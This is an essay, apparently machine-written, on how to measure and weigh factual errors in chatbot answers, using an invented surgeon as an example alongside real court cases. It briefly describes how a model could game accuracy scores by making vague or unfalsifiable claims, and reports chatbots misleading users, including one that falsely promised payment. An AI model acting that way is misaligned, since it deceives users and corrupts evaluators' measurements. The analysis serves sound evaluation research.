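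The main objection to severity weights is that they bring a judgement about harm into what looks like a measurement of accuracy. Suppose one chatbot gives ten wrong starting years and another gives one false malpractice verdict. The first chatbot scores worse if a false verdict counts as much as five wrong years, but the second scores worse if it counts as much as twenty. *Beyond Facts* (2025), which tests whether models follow all the requirements in a prompt, makes a similar choice. It gives mandatory, important and optional requirements weights of 3, 2 and 1, and says it set them "intuitively".

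*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that labels of this kind describe only the text, while harm depends on what the reader does with it. A false verdict can get the same label whether a patient notices and ignores it or cancels an operation because of it.

These objections are good reasons to publish the weights, but not to reject them. Counting every error equally is also a judgement, and a less plausible one. A tester can avoid some of the difficulty by reporting results separately for different kinds of prompts. In August 2026, OpenAI reported a set of difficult medical, legal and financial prompts separately from two other sets. GPT-5.6 Luna made over 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on the high-stakes prompts, but only about 30% fewer on the others. Someone still had to decide which prompts were high-stakes, and a question about who Dr Lund is might not have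 qualified.

### What evidence would favour one unit

The most useful evidence would come from readers' decisions. Researchers could give people chatbot answers with known errors, ask them to choose a surgeon or a dose, and see which accuracy score best predicted bad choices. If one false claim spoiled a decision however many true claims surrounded it, that would support judging whole answers. If bad decisions rose in proportion to the share of false claims, a score based on claims would be enough. Weighting errors by severity would be worth the extra complexity only if it predicted bad decisions better than equal weights did, including for readers and topics not used to set the weights.

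The case for marking the exact words that are wrong depends on whether the marks help readers. A test could show an answer to some readers with highlights and to others without, then measure how often each group rejected false statements and accepted true ones. If wide and narrow highlights worked equally well, disagreement about where an error begins would matter little in practice.

Developers could also publish each answer's length and the number of errors it contains. Readers would then not have to assume that errors are independent, and could see whether a 2% error rate comes from a few answers with many errors or many answers with one.

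## What to do with statements that nobody can check

A tester can use the medical register to check three of the five statements about Dr Lund, but not whether she privately regrets the case or is among the region's best surgeons. The answer's accuracy score is 20% if these two claims count as errors, 33% if the tester leaves them out, and 60% if only proven falsehoods count as errors.

### Why nobody can check some statements

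The table gives seven reasons, with invented examples.

| Reason | Example | What could make it checkable |
|---|---|---|
| No record exists | Her first patient was a farmer | Probably nothing |
| The record is private | Her clinic paid her €150,000 last year | Access to the clinic's accounts |
| The event is in the future | She will retire before 2035 | Waiting |
| The words are vague | Some people have raised concerns about her | Details of who, when and why |
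| It is a value judgement | She is among the region's best surgeons | Agreement on a standard |
| Experts disagree | Her usual operation works better than physiotherapy | Better trials |
| The model describes its own reasoning | "I ruled out other surgeons called Lund" | A log of its searches, but only in part |

Dr Lund's regret fits the first row if she has never expressed it, and the second if she wrote about it in a diary. For the last row, a log could show whether the chatbot looked up other surgeons, but not whether the results affected its answer. The chatbot's own account would be weak evidence, as the Google chatbot's statements about itself were in Starbuck's case.

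Some statements can be recognized as uncheckable from their wording alone. In *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), a language model uses a list of criteria to decide whether a claim is verifiable, without looking for evidence. A claim about "the war" fails if it does not identify the war. Subjective claims also fail, although a phrase such as "more suitable" can pass if it rests on economic, physical or scientific factors. A purely hypothetical claim fails, but one that states its condition ("if X happened, Y would follow") passes. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) separates ambiguous claims from unverifiable ones. "It also helps with motor function" is ambiguous because "it" could be any drug, and restoring the context might make the claim checkable. "Vanilla is the best flavor" is unverifiable because no context would make it checkable.

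Testing a statement's wording can't show whether a record exists to check it against. "Her first patient was a farmer" is specific, clear and objective, so it would pass the test even if nobody wrote down who the patient was. If the patient was a teacher, the claim is false even though no one can show it, so a verdict of "unknown" describes only the checker's evidence.

### Evidence that a checker misses

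Checkers sometimes miss evidence that exists. Min and colleagues reviewed thirty claims that their annotators had marked as unsupported and attributed three to annotator mistakes. One of the three was that Zamfir Arbore had been on the staff of the newspaper Românul, which Wikipedia confirms on the newspaper's page but not on his.

In *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), annotators compared 320 claims from model answers with up to ten Google results each. They found support for 55% and contradictions for only nine, or 2.8%. The remaining 42% were inconclusive. Some of these were too general, such as a claim that mentioned "a systematic review" without identifying it. For others, the results left out part of the claim or the connection between its parts.

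The annotators saw only titles, links and short extracts, so someone with better sources might still be able to check a claim they marked "inconclusive". In a separate sample, one claim was that Japanese people had encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. An automatic checker marked it as unsupported. None of the extracts mentioned both stuffed tigers and the period, but a historian might be able to settle the question.

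Two checkers can also disagree about the same claims. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) examined 2,000 claims generated by Reddit Answers, an AI search tool that summarises Reddit comments. A program called MiniCheck rated 28.8% of them unsupported, while a language model rated 11.0% unsupported. Only 8.7% were rated unsupported by both, and 31.1% by at least one. Both checkers found the highest rate in finance, so comparisons between topics may be more reliable than the percentages.

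A tester can avoid some confusion by saying where the checker looked. In *DEER* (2025), a test of AI-written research reports, "not supported" means that the cited document is irrelevant to the claim or does not contain the basis for it. That is a fair criticism of the citation, but another document might still support the claim.

### How the main measures count these claims

Min and colleagues' measure, FACTSCORE, counts every unsupported claim against the model. The score for one answer is:

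f = supported claims ÷ all claims

A model's overall score is the average over only the prompts it answered, so declining difficult ones can raise the score. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the requests for biographies and scored 58.3%. If each refusal had counted as zero, it would have scored 50.0%. InstructGPT, an older model that almost never declined, would have stayed at about 42%.

FACTSCORE assumes there is no debate about whether the source supports a claim. This is reasonable for biographies but not for advice, stories or explanations. Song and colleagues therefore designed VERISCORE to extract only verifiable claims, which they define as descriptions of a single event or state. It ignores opinions, advice and fiction. Biographies contained about two verifiable claims per sentence, while short stories contained about three per hundred sentences.

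VERISCORE still counts a claim against the model if the claim sounds checkable but the search finds no evidence for it. Contradictions were so rare that Song and colleagues merged "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into one "unsupported" category.

The measure also rewards answers for including enough supported claims:

- Precision, P, is the share of the extracted claims that have support.
- Recall, R, is the number of supported claims divided by K, up to a maximum of 1. K is the median number of claims in all the models' answers to that kind of prompt.
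- The score is 2PR ÷ (P + R), which is high only if both P and R are high.

This way of scoring makes long answers look better. One version of GPT-3.5 wrote about 9 sentences per answer and scored 43.5, while another wrote about 16 and scored 56.0. Song and colleagues attribute the lower score to the shorter answers, and doubt that longer answers are always preferable.

Researchers still use both approaches. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of FACTSCORE, and *VeriFastScore* (2025) is a faster version of VERISCORE. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VERISCORE with GPT-5 as the underlying model. *EAVer* (2026) trains an AI agent to check long answers with only two labels, "supported" and "unsupported". The agent looks up a group of related claims unless it is highly confident about all of them, so it might label a popular falsehood "supported" without searching.

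Other checkers keep a third category for claims that the evidence does not settle. Wang and colleagues also use it when some search results support a claim and others contradict it. The third category keeps unsettled claims separate from false ones, but anyone who wants a single percentage must still decide how to count the unsettled claims.

### Dr Lund's answer under three rules

One of the five claims about Dr Lund is true, two are false, and two can't be checked. If unsupported claims count as wrong, as in FACTSCORE, one of five is right, or 20%. If only checkable claims count, one of three is right, or 33%. If only proven falsehoods count as wrong, three of five count as right, or 60%.

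VERISCORE might give the answer a precision of 25% rather than 33%. Regretting something is a state, so the program could extract that claim and find no support for it, which would leave one claim in four supported.

A model could raise each of these percentages with no new information about Dr Lund. The table shows how different changes to the answer affect them.

| Change to the answer | Unsupported claims count as wrong | Only checkable claims count | Only proven falsehoods count as wrong |
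|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 33% | 60% |
| Leave out the two uncheckable claims | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Add five claims about her private feelings | 10% | 33% | 80% |
| Replace the two false claims with vague ones | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Keep only the year she qualified | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A model might replace specific claims with vague ones, such as "She has been at her clinic for a while" and "Her record has raised questions". The second would still put patients off, but a checker could no longer prove it false. If only proven falsehoods count as errors, the model can also raise its score from 60% to 80% by making up five more feelings.

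When unsupported claims count as wrong, this kind of vagueness doesn't raise the score, but a broader claim can. Replacing "2015" with the true statement "She joined her clinic in the 2010s" would raise it from 20% to 40%. The patient would learn less but would no longer be misinformed about the date.

Under all three rules, an answer can get a perfect score by saying less. VERISCORE's recall term reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. If K is 3 and the program extracts only the three checkable claims, the original answer scores 0.33, while an answer giving only the year she qualified scores 0.50. An answer with three true claims would score 1.

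### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

A chatbot can also avoid an unsupported claim by saying "I don't know." *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al.) argues that most tests discourage this. They give one point for a correct answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know," so a guess can raise the score but can't lower it. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper reviews, nine give no credit for "I don't know." The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its instructions could lead a grader to rate that response below a fair answer with factual errors.

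Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on the SimpleQA questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. When instructed never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy came from declining to answer rather than from having less knowledge.

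The proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the prompt. Some school and university entrance exams have used such penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT. If a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L, a model with probability *p* of being right can expect this score from answering:

p − (1 − p)L

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than L/(1 + L). The next table applies the formula to a model that is 40% or 80% likely to be right about the year Dr Lund joined her clinic.

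| Penalty L | Answer only if *p* is above | Expected score at 40% | Expected score at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.4 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −5.0 | −1.0 |

(The 2025 paper pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3, as in the *Nature* version.)

Kalai and colleagues want the penalty for wrong answers to be explicit because the right penalty depends on the use. If the penalty is stated, a model can guess in a quiz and hold back on a medical question, but if it is hidden, no single model will be best for every use. They also observe that accuracy can never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer, but a model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining.

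The method has a gap for statements that nobody can check. A grader can penalise a wrong birthday because the right one is on file, but it has nothing to compare with a claim about Dr Lund's regrets. A test could include questions about private feelings and count abstention as the correct response. Without such questions, developers have to hope that a model trained to admit ignorance about birthdays will also admit it about regrets.

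### Tests of penalties for guessing

At least one prominent benchmark now penalises wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered the other 9%. If the benchmark subtracted nine points for each wrong answer instead of one, the model would have scored higher by declining every question.

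The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%. Fable 5.2's rate works out at more than half (12 out of 21), even though it leads on the other two measures. In an earlier table from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that knows very little can get such a low rate by declining to answer almost every question it would get wrong.

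Stating the penalty helps somewhat. In their *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues gave four leading models SimpleQA questions with and without the scoring rule. With a penalty of 1, stating the rule raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. All four models abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 each scored below zero, which is worse than if it had never answered.

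Other researchers found that models responded even less to penalties. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave eleven leading models questions in mathematics, medicine and science, with penalties from 1 to 100 for wrong answers. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time while getting more than 10% of the answers wrong. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that instructing models to use their stated confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

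A model that abstains more often is not necessarily following the confidence threshold it was given. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of small open models. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points instead of increasing it. The models responded to the explicit option to abstain but barely to the threshold, even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was correct. These models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the largest systems.

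Training works better than instructions, at least with a fixed penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on hard math problems, giving it 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Mostly abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | Near 0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | About 6% |
| 10 | About 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

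A penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors with almost no loss of right answers. Raising it to 10 cut errors by another 3.5 points but cut right answers by about 25 points. In a separate experiment with logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 made the model abstain every time.

It is harder to train one model to follow whatever penalty the user states. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) put a randomly chosen threshold in each training prompt, but the trained model refused at about the same rate whatever the threshold was. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that the researchers thought the wide range of thresholds made it hard for the model to learn a consistent strategy.

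### Whether lack of support is itself an error

Someone who tells a patient that Dr Lund regrets the case implies that they have a reason to think so. If a chatbot says it without a source, it misleads the patient about how much is known, even if Dr Lund does regret the case. This is the best argument for treating an unsupported assertion as a fault, and it applies most clearly when nobody could have known whether the assertion was true.

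Counting an unsupported claim as wrong is harder to justify when the checker may have missed the evidence. In Song and colleagues' sample, counting every unsupported claim as wrong would give an error rate of 45%, although the annotators could show only 2.8% to be false. The real share of false claims could be anywhere between those two figures. Min and colleagues found that the share of claims in ChatGPT's biographies that Wikipedia supported dropped from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure. ChatGPT probably made more errors about obscure people, but some of the drop may have come from Wikipedia containing less information about them.

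Counting only false statements as inaccurate avoids this problem, because a correct answer about the year Dr Lund qualified stays accurate even if the register has lost the page. But a tester can count only the statements that someone can prove false, so the score rewards models for making claims that nobody can disprove. A benchmark can't deal with this as a court does, by deciding which side has to prove its case, because a benchmark has no opposing sides.

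A third position is to judge the confidence a model expresses. On this view, "Dr Lund may regret the case" and "Dr Lund regrets the case" deserve different marks. A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence are true, and likewise at other levels. This approach would let a chatbot offer a useful guess without presenting it as fact.

Some evidence suggests that models have the information they would need to abstain when they are likely to be wrong. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B was wrong more often when its confidence was lower. With no stated threshold, the model was more likely to abstain than answer when its confidence was below about 39%. Developers can also improve calibration. *CalibraRL* (2026) rewarded two small models for honest confidence and suitable abstentions, which reduced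 the average gap between confidence and accuracy by about 31% on the questions they answered.

A well-calibrated model can still give bad answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that got every question wrong would be perfectly calibrated if it gave each answer 0% confidence. They also warn that precise probabilities can sound absurd, as in "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

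Calibration also can't be measured on statements that nobody can check, because measuring it requires knowing which ones are true. A developer would have to measure it on other questions and assume that it carries over. Moon's results give a reason to be cautious about that assumption. Moon tested a program outside the model that used adjusted confidence scores to decide which answers to show. The program worked reasonably well on questions like those used for the adjustment. But when Moon adjusted the scores on one set of trivia questions and applied the same adjustment to another, the program did worse at the 75% threshold than offering the model the option to abstain.

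Evaluators should count unsupported claims separately from false ones. A chatbot that invents Dr Lund's feelings has a different fault from one that gets her starting year wrong, and a developer would correct the two faults differently. Expressed confidence is a good basis for judging claims that someone can eventually check, but evaluators still need to check whether the model had any grounds for a claim.

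### Choosing a rule for a particular use

A tester could have experts thoroughly investigate a few hundred claims that the usual checker found unsupported but that a better search might settle. If nearly all of them are true, the checker's sources are too limited, and counting such claims as errors would be misleading. If half are false, leaving them out of the score would hide a serious problem. The tester would need to repeat this for each subject, because a checker that works well on famous people may miss most of the evidence about local surgeons.

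The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how many right answers users would give up to avoid it. If a hospital would give up three, the penalty should be 3, and its chatbot should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Mohamadi and colleagues trained mathematics models with different penalties. Compared with the model trained with a penalty of 1, the one trained with a penalty of 10 loses about seven more right answers for each additional error it avoids. The first model would therefore suit the hospital better, but a pharmacy that would give up ten right answers to prevent one wrong dose should choose the second.

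No investigation will settle a claim about someone's private feelings, so how to treat it depends on what the reader needs. A novelist who wants ideas for a character loses nothing if the feelings are invented. A patient choosing a surgeon needs facts with a source, so a chatbot for patients should lose marks for stating that Dr Lund regrets the case unless it can cite something she said or wrote. A prediction that she will retire before 2035 can be checked later, so a tester can record the chatbot's confidence now and score it when the date arrives.

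## When a false statement does harm and when it does not

An editor could correct either false statement about Dr Lund, the wrong starting year or the guilty verdict, by changing or adding one word. But the guilty verdict is much more likely to do harm.

A false statement usually does harm in steps. Someone sees it, believes it and acts on it, nobody catches the mistake in time, and someone suffers a loss. If we know how likely each step is once the earlier ones have happened, we can calculate the expected harm, which is the average harm per answer:

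Expected harm = P(sees) × P(believes) × P(acts) × P(nobody catches it) × loss

The figures in the table are invented.

| Step | Wrong year | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A patient notices the statement | 50% | 80% |
| The patient believes it | 80% | 50% |
| The patient acts on it | 1% | 50% |
| Nobody catches the mistake in time | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of a loss | 0.2% | 10% |
| Size of the loss | €20 | €2,000 |
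| Expected harm per answer | €0.04 | €200 |

A person who acts on the wrong year copies it into an insurance form, and someone later has to correct it. If a patient chooses another surgeon because of the false verdict, Dr Lund loses €2,000 in fees. Patients are less likely to believe the verdict than the year, but its expected harm is 5,000 times as large, because it is 50 times as likely to cause a loss and the loss is 100 times as large.

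The same error can differ greatly in how likely it is to do harm, and how much, in another setting. If a pension office used the chatbot to look up when Dr Lund started work, it would act on the wrong year almost every time, and she could lose far more than €20. Repetition also adds to the harm. If a patient tells five friends about the verdict, five more people may believe it without having seen the chatbot's warning that it can make mistakes.

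### Harms that need no believer

A false statement can harm the person it describes even if nobody believes it, because the fear that someone will is itself a harm. Arve Hjalmar Holmen knew he had not murdered his sons, but he had to worry about who else might read that he had. Robby Starbuck told a Delaware court that he feared an attack on his family over crimes he had not committed.

Checking also takes time, which the calculation above doesn't include. In the example, 400 of every 1,000 patients notice the false verdict and don't believe it. If each spends ten minutes looking it up, they lose about 67 hours in total.

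### Medical decisions with a chatbot's help

A model's accuracy can be a poor guide to what its users will do. Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford showed this in a randomised study, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group could use any other source. The researchers also gave the problems directly to the models.

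| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right kind of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot did no better than the control group on either question. Some did not tell the model about important symptoms, and others got a correct suggestion but did not use it.

A user can still make the wrong decision when the model is correct, so a low error rate does not guarantee safety. But people who overlook good suggestions may overlook bad ones too, so we can't assume that every false answer leads to a bad choice. On their own, the models chose the right kind of care only slightly more than half the time.

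Nobody in the study was ill, and the models date from 2024. Someone with real chest pain might describe it more carefully, or might be too frightened to. But the risk remains in newer products. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*, a study published in February 2026 found that ChatGPT's health tool often gave poor advice, especially in emergencies. Errors are more dangerous in emergencies because there is little time to catch them.

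### Inventions in speech transcripts

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to count harmful errors made by Whisper, OpenAI's program for turning speech into text. Like a chatbot, Whisper generates text one token at a time, and it sometimes adds sentences that nobody spoke. In 2023, the team ran 13,140 short recordings through it, taken from interviews with people who had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group who did not.

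To find invented text, the researchers transcribed the same recordings twice, a few days or weeks apart. They picked out transcripts that differed between the two runs and were longer than what the speaker had said, then checked them by hand. They confirmed invented text in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. The method would miss invented text that came out the same both times, so the true rate may have been higher.

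The two runs produced 312 transcripts with inventions, and the researchers judged 38% of these harmful:

- 19% included violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes.
- 13% included false names, relationships or illnesses.
- 8% included text that suggested a false authority, such as a newsreader or a website.

A few transcripts belonged to more than one group. In one recording, the speaker said that someone had to call the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, and Whisper added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller". In another, it ended part of the Cinderella story with "Thank you for watching!" Koenecke and colleagues counted the added thanks as false authority because text that makes a speaker sound like a video presenter could help someone deceive readers. Most readers would probably find it harmless.

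The 38% is therefore the share of inventions that could do harm. The study used research recordings and did not follow anyone who relied on the transcripts, so it cannot show how many did. The danger depends on who reads a transcript and whether they can still hear the recording. A doctor who finds an unfamiliar drug in a patient's notes can check the audio if the clinic has kept it, but otherwise may have only the patient's memory to go on.

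The risk is also greater for people with aphasia. Whisper invented more text when recordings had long stretches without speech, which are common when they talk. A follow-up, *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), compared six transcription services using transcripts from October 2023. For every service, the word error rate, which compares the number of wrong, missing and added words with the number spoken, was 6 to 10 percentage points higher for speakers with aphasia than for the control group. Mei and colleagues warn that this measure handles inventions badly. It counts added words regardless of their meaning, so an added diagnosis raises the error rate no more than a few added pleasantries.

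Later tests used audio with no speech, so any text produced was invented. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which one version of Whisper produced text for 40.3% of such recordings. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 86.9% for the same version on a different set of recordings, and that adjusting the program's internal activations reduced the rate to 27.3%. But much of the text in the 2025 study was fillers, subtitle phrases and markers for applause. Adding such text to 40% of recordings without speech may do less harm than adding a false illness to 1% of medical notes.

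### Invented citations in court

Courts offer unusually good evidence about errors that people acted on, because opponents and judges check legal citations and judges publish their decisions. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin, collects decisions about material invented by AI. It mainly includes cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, and leaves out mere allegations.

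*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database had 1,455 cases in mid-May 2026 and 2,334 by late November, but new cases have become less frequent. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By 23 November he had found only 117 in the fourth quarter, a rate that would give about 200 for the whole quarter. He attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools, and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

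This is encouraging because lawyers appear to be using AI more. Nadia Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. But most of the cases involve self-represented litigants, not lawyers, and the recent figures may rise as Charlotin finds more decisions.

The database can't show how many false citations went unnoticed. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools, even though they look up real documents. At anything like that rate, the database would probably contain far more than 2,334 cases unless lawyers remove most of the errors before filing or courts miss many of them.

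The errors that remain may also be harder to see. Nadia Hicks describes research in which even the strongest models sometimes made unnecessary concessions on their client's behalf, or relied on decisions that a court had since set aside. A quick search can show that a case does not exist, but someone has to read a real case to find out that it does not support an argument.

The best-known dispute, *Mata v. Avianca*, shows how an attempt at correction can fail. Two New York lawyers used ChatGPT for a brief in 2023 and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the other side and the judge questioned the decisions, the lawyers submitted purported copies, which ChatGPT had also generated. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to the judges whose names appeared on the invented decisions.

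The lawyers believed the false decisions were real. The court did not, but it and the other side still had to spend time looking for them. Someone without a lawyer can face more than a fine. In *Scott v. Federal National Mortgage Association*, a court dismissed the complaint of a person without a lawyer who had cited two invented cases, and ordered them to pay the other side's legal fees and costs.

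### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A false answer can cost the user money without hurting anyone's reputation. On 11 November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the actual policy, which did not allow applications after the trip.

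Moffatt bought full-price tickets there and back and applied for the reduction on 17 November. Air Canada refused. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still did not pay.

Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had been careless, that relying on the statement was reasonable, and that this reliance caused a loss. These requirements largely match the steps in the chain from error to harm.

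Air Canada argued that it was not liable for its chatbot's answers. Rivers called this a "remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The airline also pointed to the page with the correct policy, but did not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at such short notice at the full fare.

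He then awarded Moffatt CA$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the bereavement fare for the same flights. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to CA$812.02.

The calculation includes two mistakes of its own. The tickets cost $1,640.36 according to the prices in the decision, but Rivers used $1,630.36. He also gave the reduced price of the outbound flight as $474.23, but its parts add up to $464.23. Each mistake took $10 off the damages, so Moffatt was awarded $20 less than the correct amount of $670.88, a loss hardly worth an appeal.

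### The Hangzhou campus

In June 2025, a man named Liang asked a Chinese chatbot about a university and got false information about one of its campuses. When he objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right, said it would pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

Some details are uncertain because the court had published only an account of the case, not the full judgment, when lawyers first analysed it. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports that the chatbot invented a campus, while City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000, court says it doesn't have to pay* reports that it gave the wrong location for a main campus. Some reports call Liang a student, but City News Service says he was helping with a sibling's application.

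The court dismissed the claim in December 2025. It held that the chatbot could not make a binding promise, either for itself or for the company. It also treated the chatbot as a service, not a product, so under Chinese law Liang had to prove that the company was at fault, whereas a company can be liable for a defective product without fault.

CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) describes how the court judged fault. A company must warn users clearly that answers may be wrong and use industry-standard measures to make them more reliable, but it does not have to guarantee that every answer is accurate. The court found that this company had met both requirements.

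Liang also failed to show actual harm. According to Sixth Tone, the court found that the false information had not affected his later decisions. Any influence it had ended when he looked at official admissions documents. If his sibling had turned down another university because of the answer, there might have been a loss, but Liang would still have had to show that the company was at fault.

Both Moffatt and Liang got false information from a company's chatbot, but only Moffatt's airline had to pay. Much of the difference comes from what each person could reasonably rely on. An airline knows its own refund policy, so a customer can expect its website to state it correctly. A general chatbot answers questions about everything, and few people would expect its maker to have checked the campuses of every university. Relying on the chatbot's offer of 100,000 yuan would be even less reasonable.

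### The Florida pastor's suit

Scott Winters, a pastor who lives in Florida, alleges much greater losses in a suit he filed against OpenAI in July 2026. No court has yet decided whether his account is true. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), he began using ChatGPT in 2024 for everyday questions and gradually came to rely on it for health advice, after several doctors had largely dismissed his symptoms.

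At first, ChatGPT told him when to see a doctor. The complaint alleges that it did this less often as the conversations went on, while giving him a diagnosis and a recovery plan. In mid-2025 it allegedly advised him to stay in a recliner and move little, and told him that his dizzy spells would not be serious until he had eight to ten more. His family urged him to get medical care.

On 13 July 2025, he asked ChatGPT about tenderness in his groin. It allegedly called the tenderness "very likely another minor piece of the long story" and not dangerous. Hours later, blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him. He says his doctors thought his immobility had probably caused the clots, and that he has since lost his job, ministry and home.

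If the complaint is correct, every step in the chain occurred, because Winters believed the advice, acted on it, and called 911 only when he suddenly had heart palpitations and shortness of breath. The court would still have to decide whether, without ChatGPT's advice, he would have moved more or gone to hospital, and whether that would have prevented the clots. OpenAI told Futurism that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never replace medical care, and that it is too simple to treat chatbots as the whole explanation for people's medical decisions.

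The remark about his groin also shows why a true sentence can still be risky. Suppose such tenderness is minor in 95 of 100 patients like him. "Very likely" would then be accurate, but staying at home would still be terrible advice, because the other five patients might die and seeing a doctor is little trouble.

This is probably not the first known suit over bad medical advice from a general-purpose chatbot, although The Next Web reports that it is. In May 2026, a family sued OpenAI over the overdose of their son, a college student, alleging that he had followed ChatGPT's advice about mixing substances (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, 2026). In a later suit, parents allege that their daughter died after ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

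### Small errors repeated to millions

Moffatt, Liang and Winters could each point to one answer, or one series of answers, and describe its effect on them, but often nobody can. Suppose a chatbot tells five million people that an application form requires a document that it doesn't, and each spends two minutes looking for it. Together they lose about 167,000 hours, or roughly a hundred years of full-time work, but no one will sue because each person's loss is so small. Even Moffatt, who had lost hundreds of dollars and had a screenshot, needed fifteen months to get a decision.

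By the same arithmetic, five million answers that get Dr Lund's starting year wrong, at four cents each, would do €200,000 of expected harm, as much as a thousand answers with the false verdict. Most people would still think the verdict worse, because it takes the whole amount from one surgeon. A regulator who only added up losses would miss this difference, and a court that only heard individual claims would miss the harm from the five million wrong years.

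Errors repeated to everyone are also harder to catch, because patients who compare their answers will find that they match.

Wachter and colleagues had this sort of slow, collective damage in mind when they proposed a legal duty to minimise careless speech, but they did not measure it. There is still little direct evidence. As a rough projection from the transcription study's 2023 rates, a million ten-second recordings would produce about 14,000 inventions, about 5,300 of them potentially harmful. The real figure could be quite different for today's programs and for a more typical group of speakers, and the projection does not estimate how many people would be injured.

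The court database comes closer because it counts errors that reached another person and took up a court's time. These errors can also last, because judges often name the invented cases when they reject them, and the false citations can then enter the legal record along with the decision. UNC Law Library discusses how legal databases represent these invented cases. An entry without a clear label could make an invented case seem real to the next researcher.

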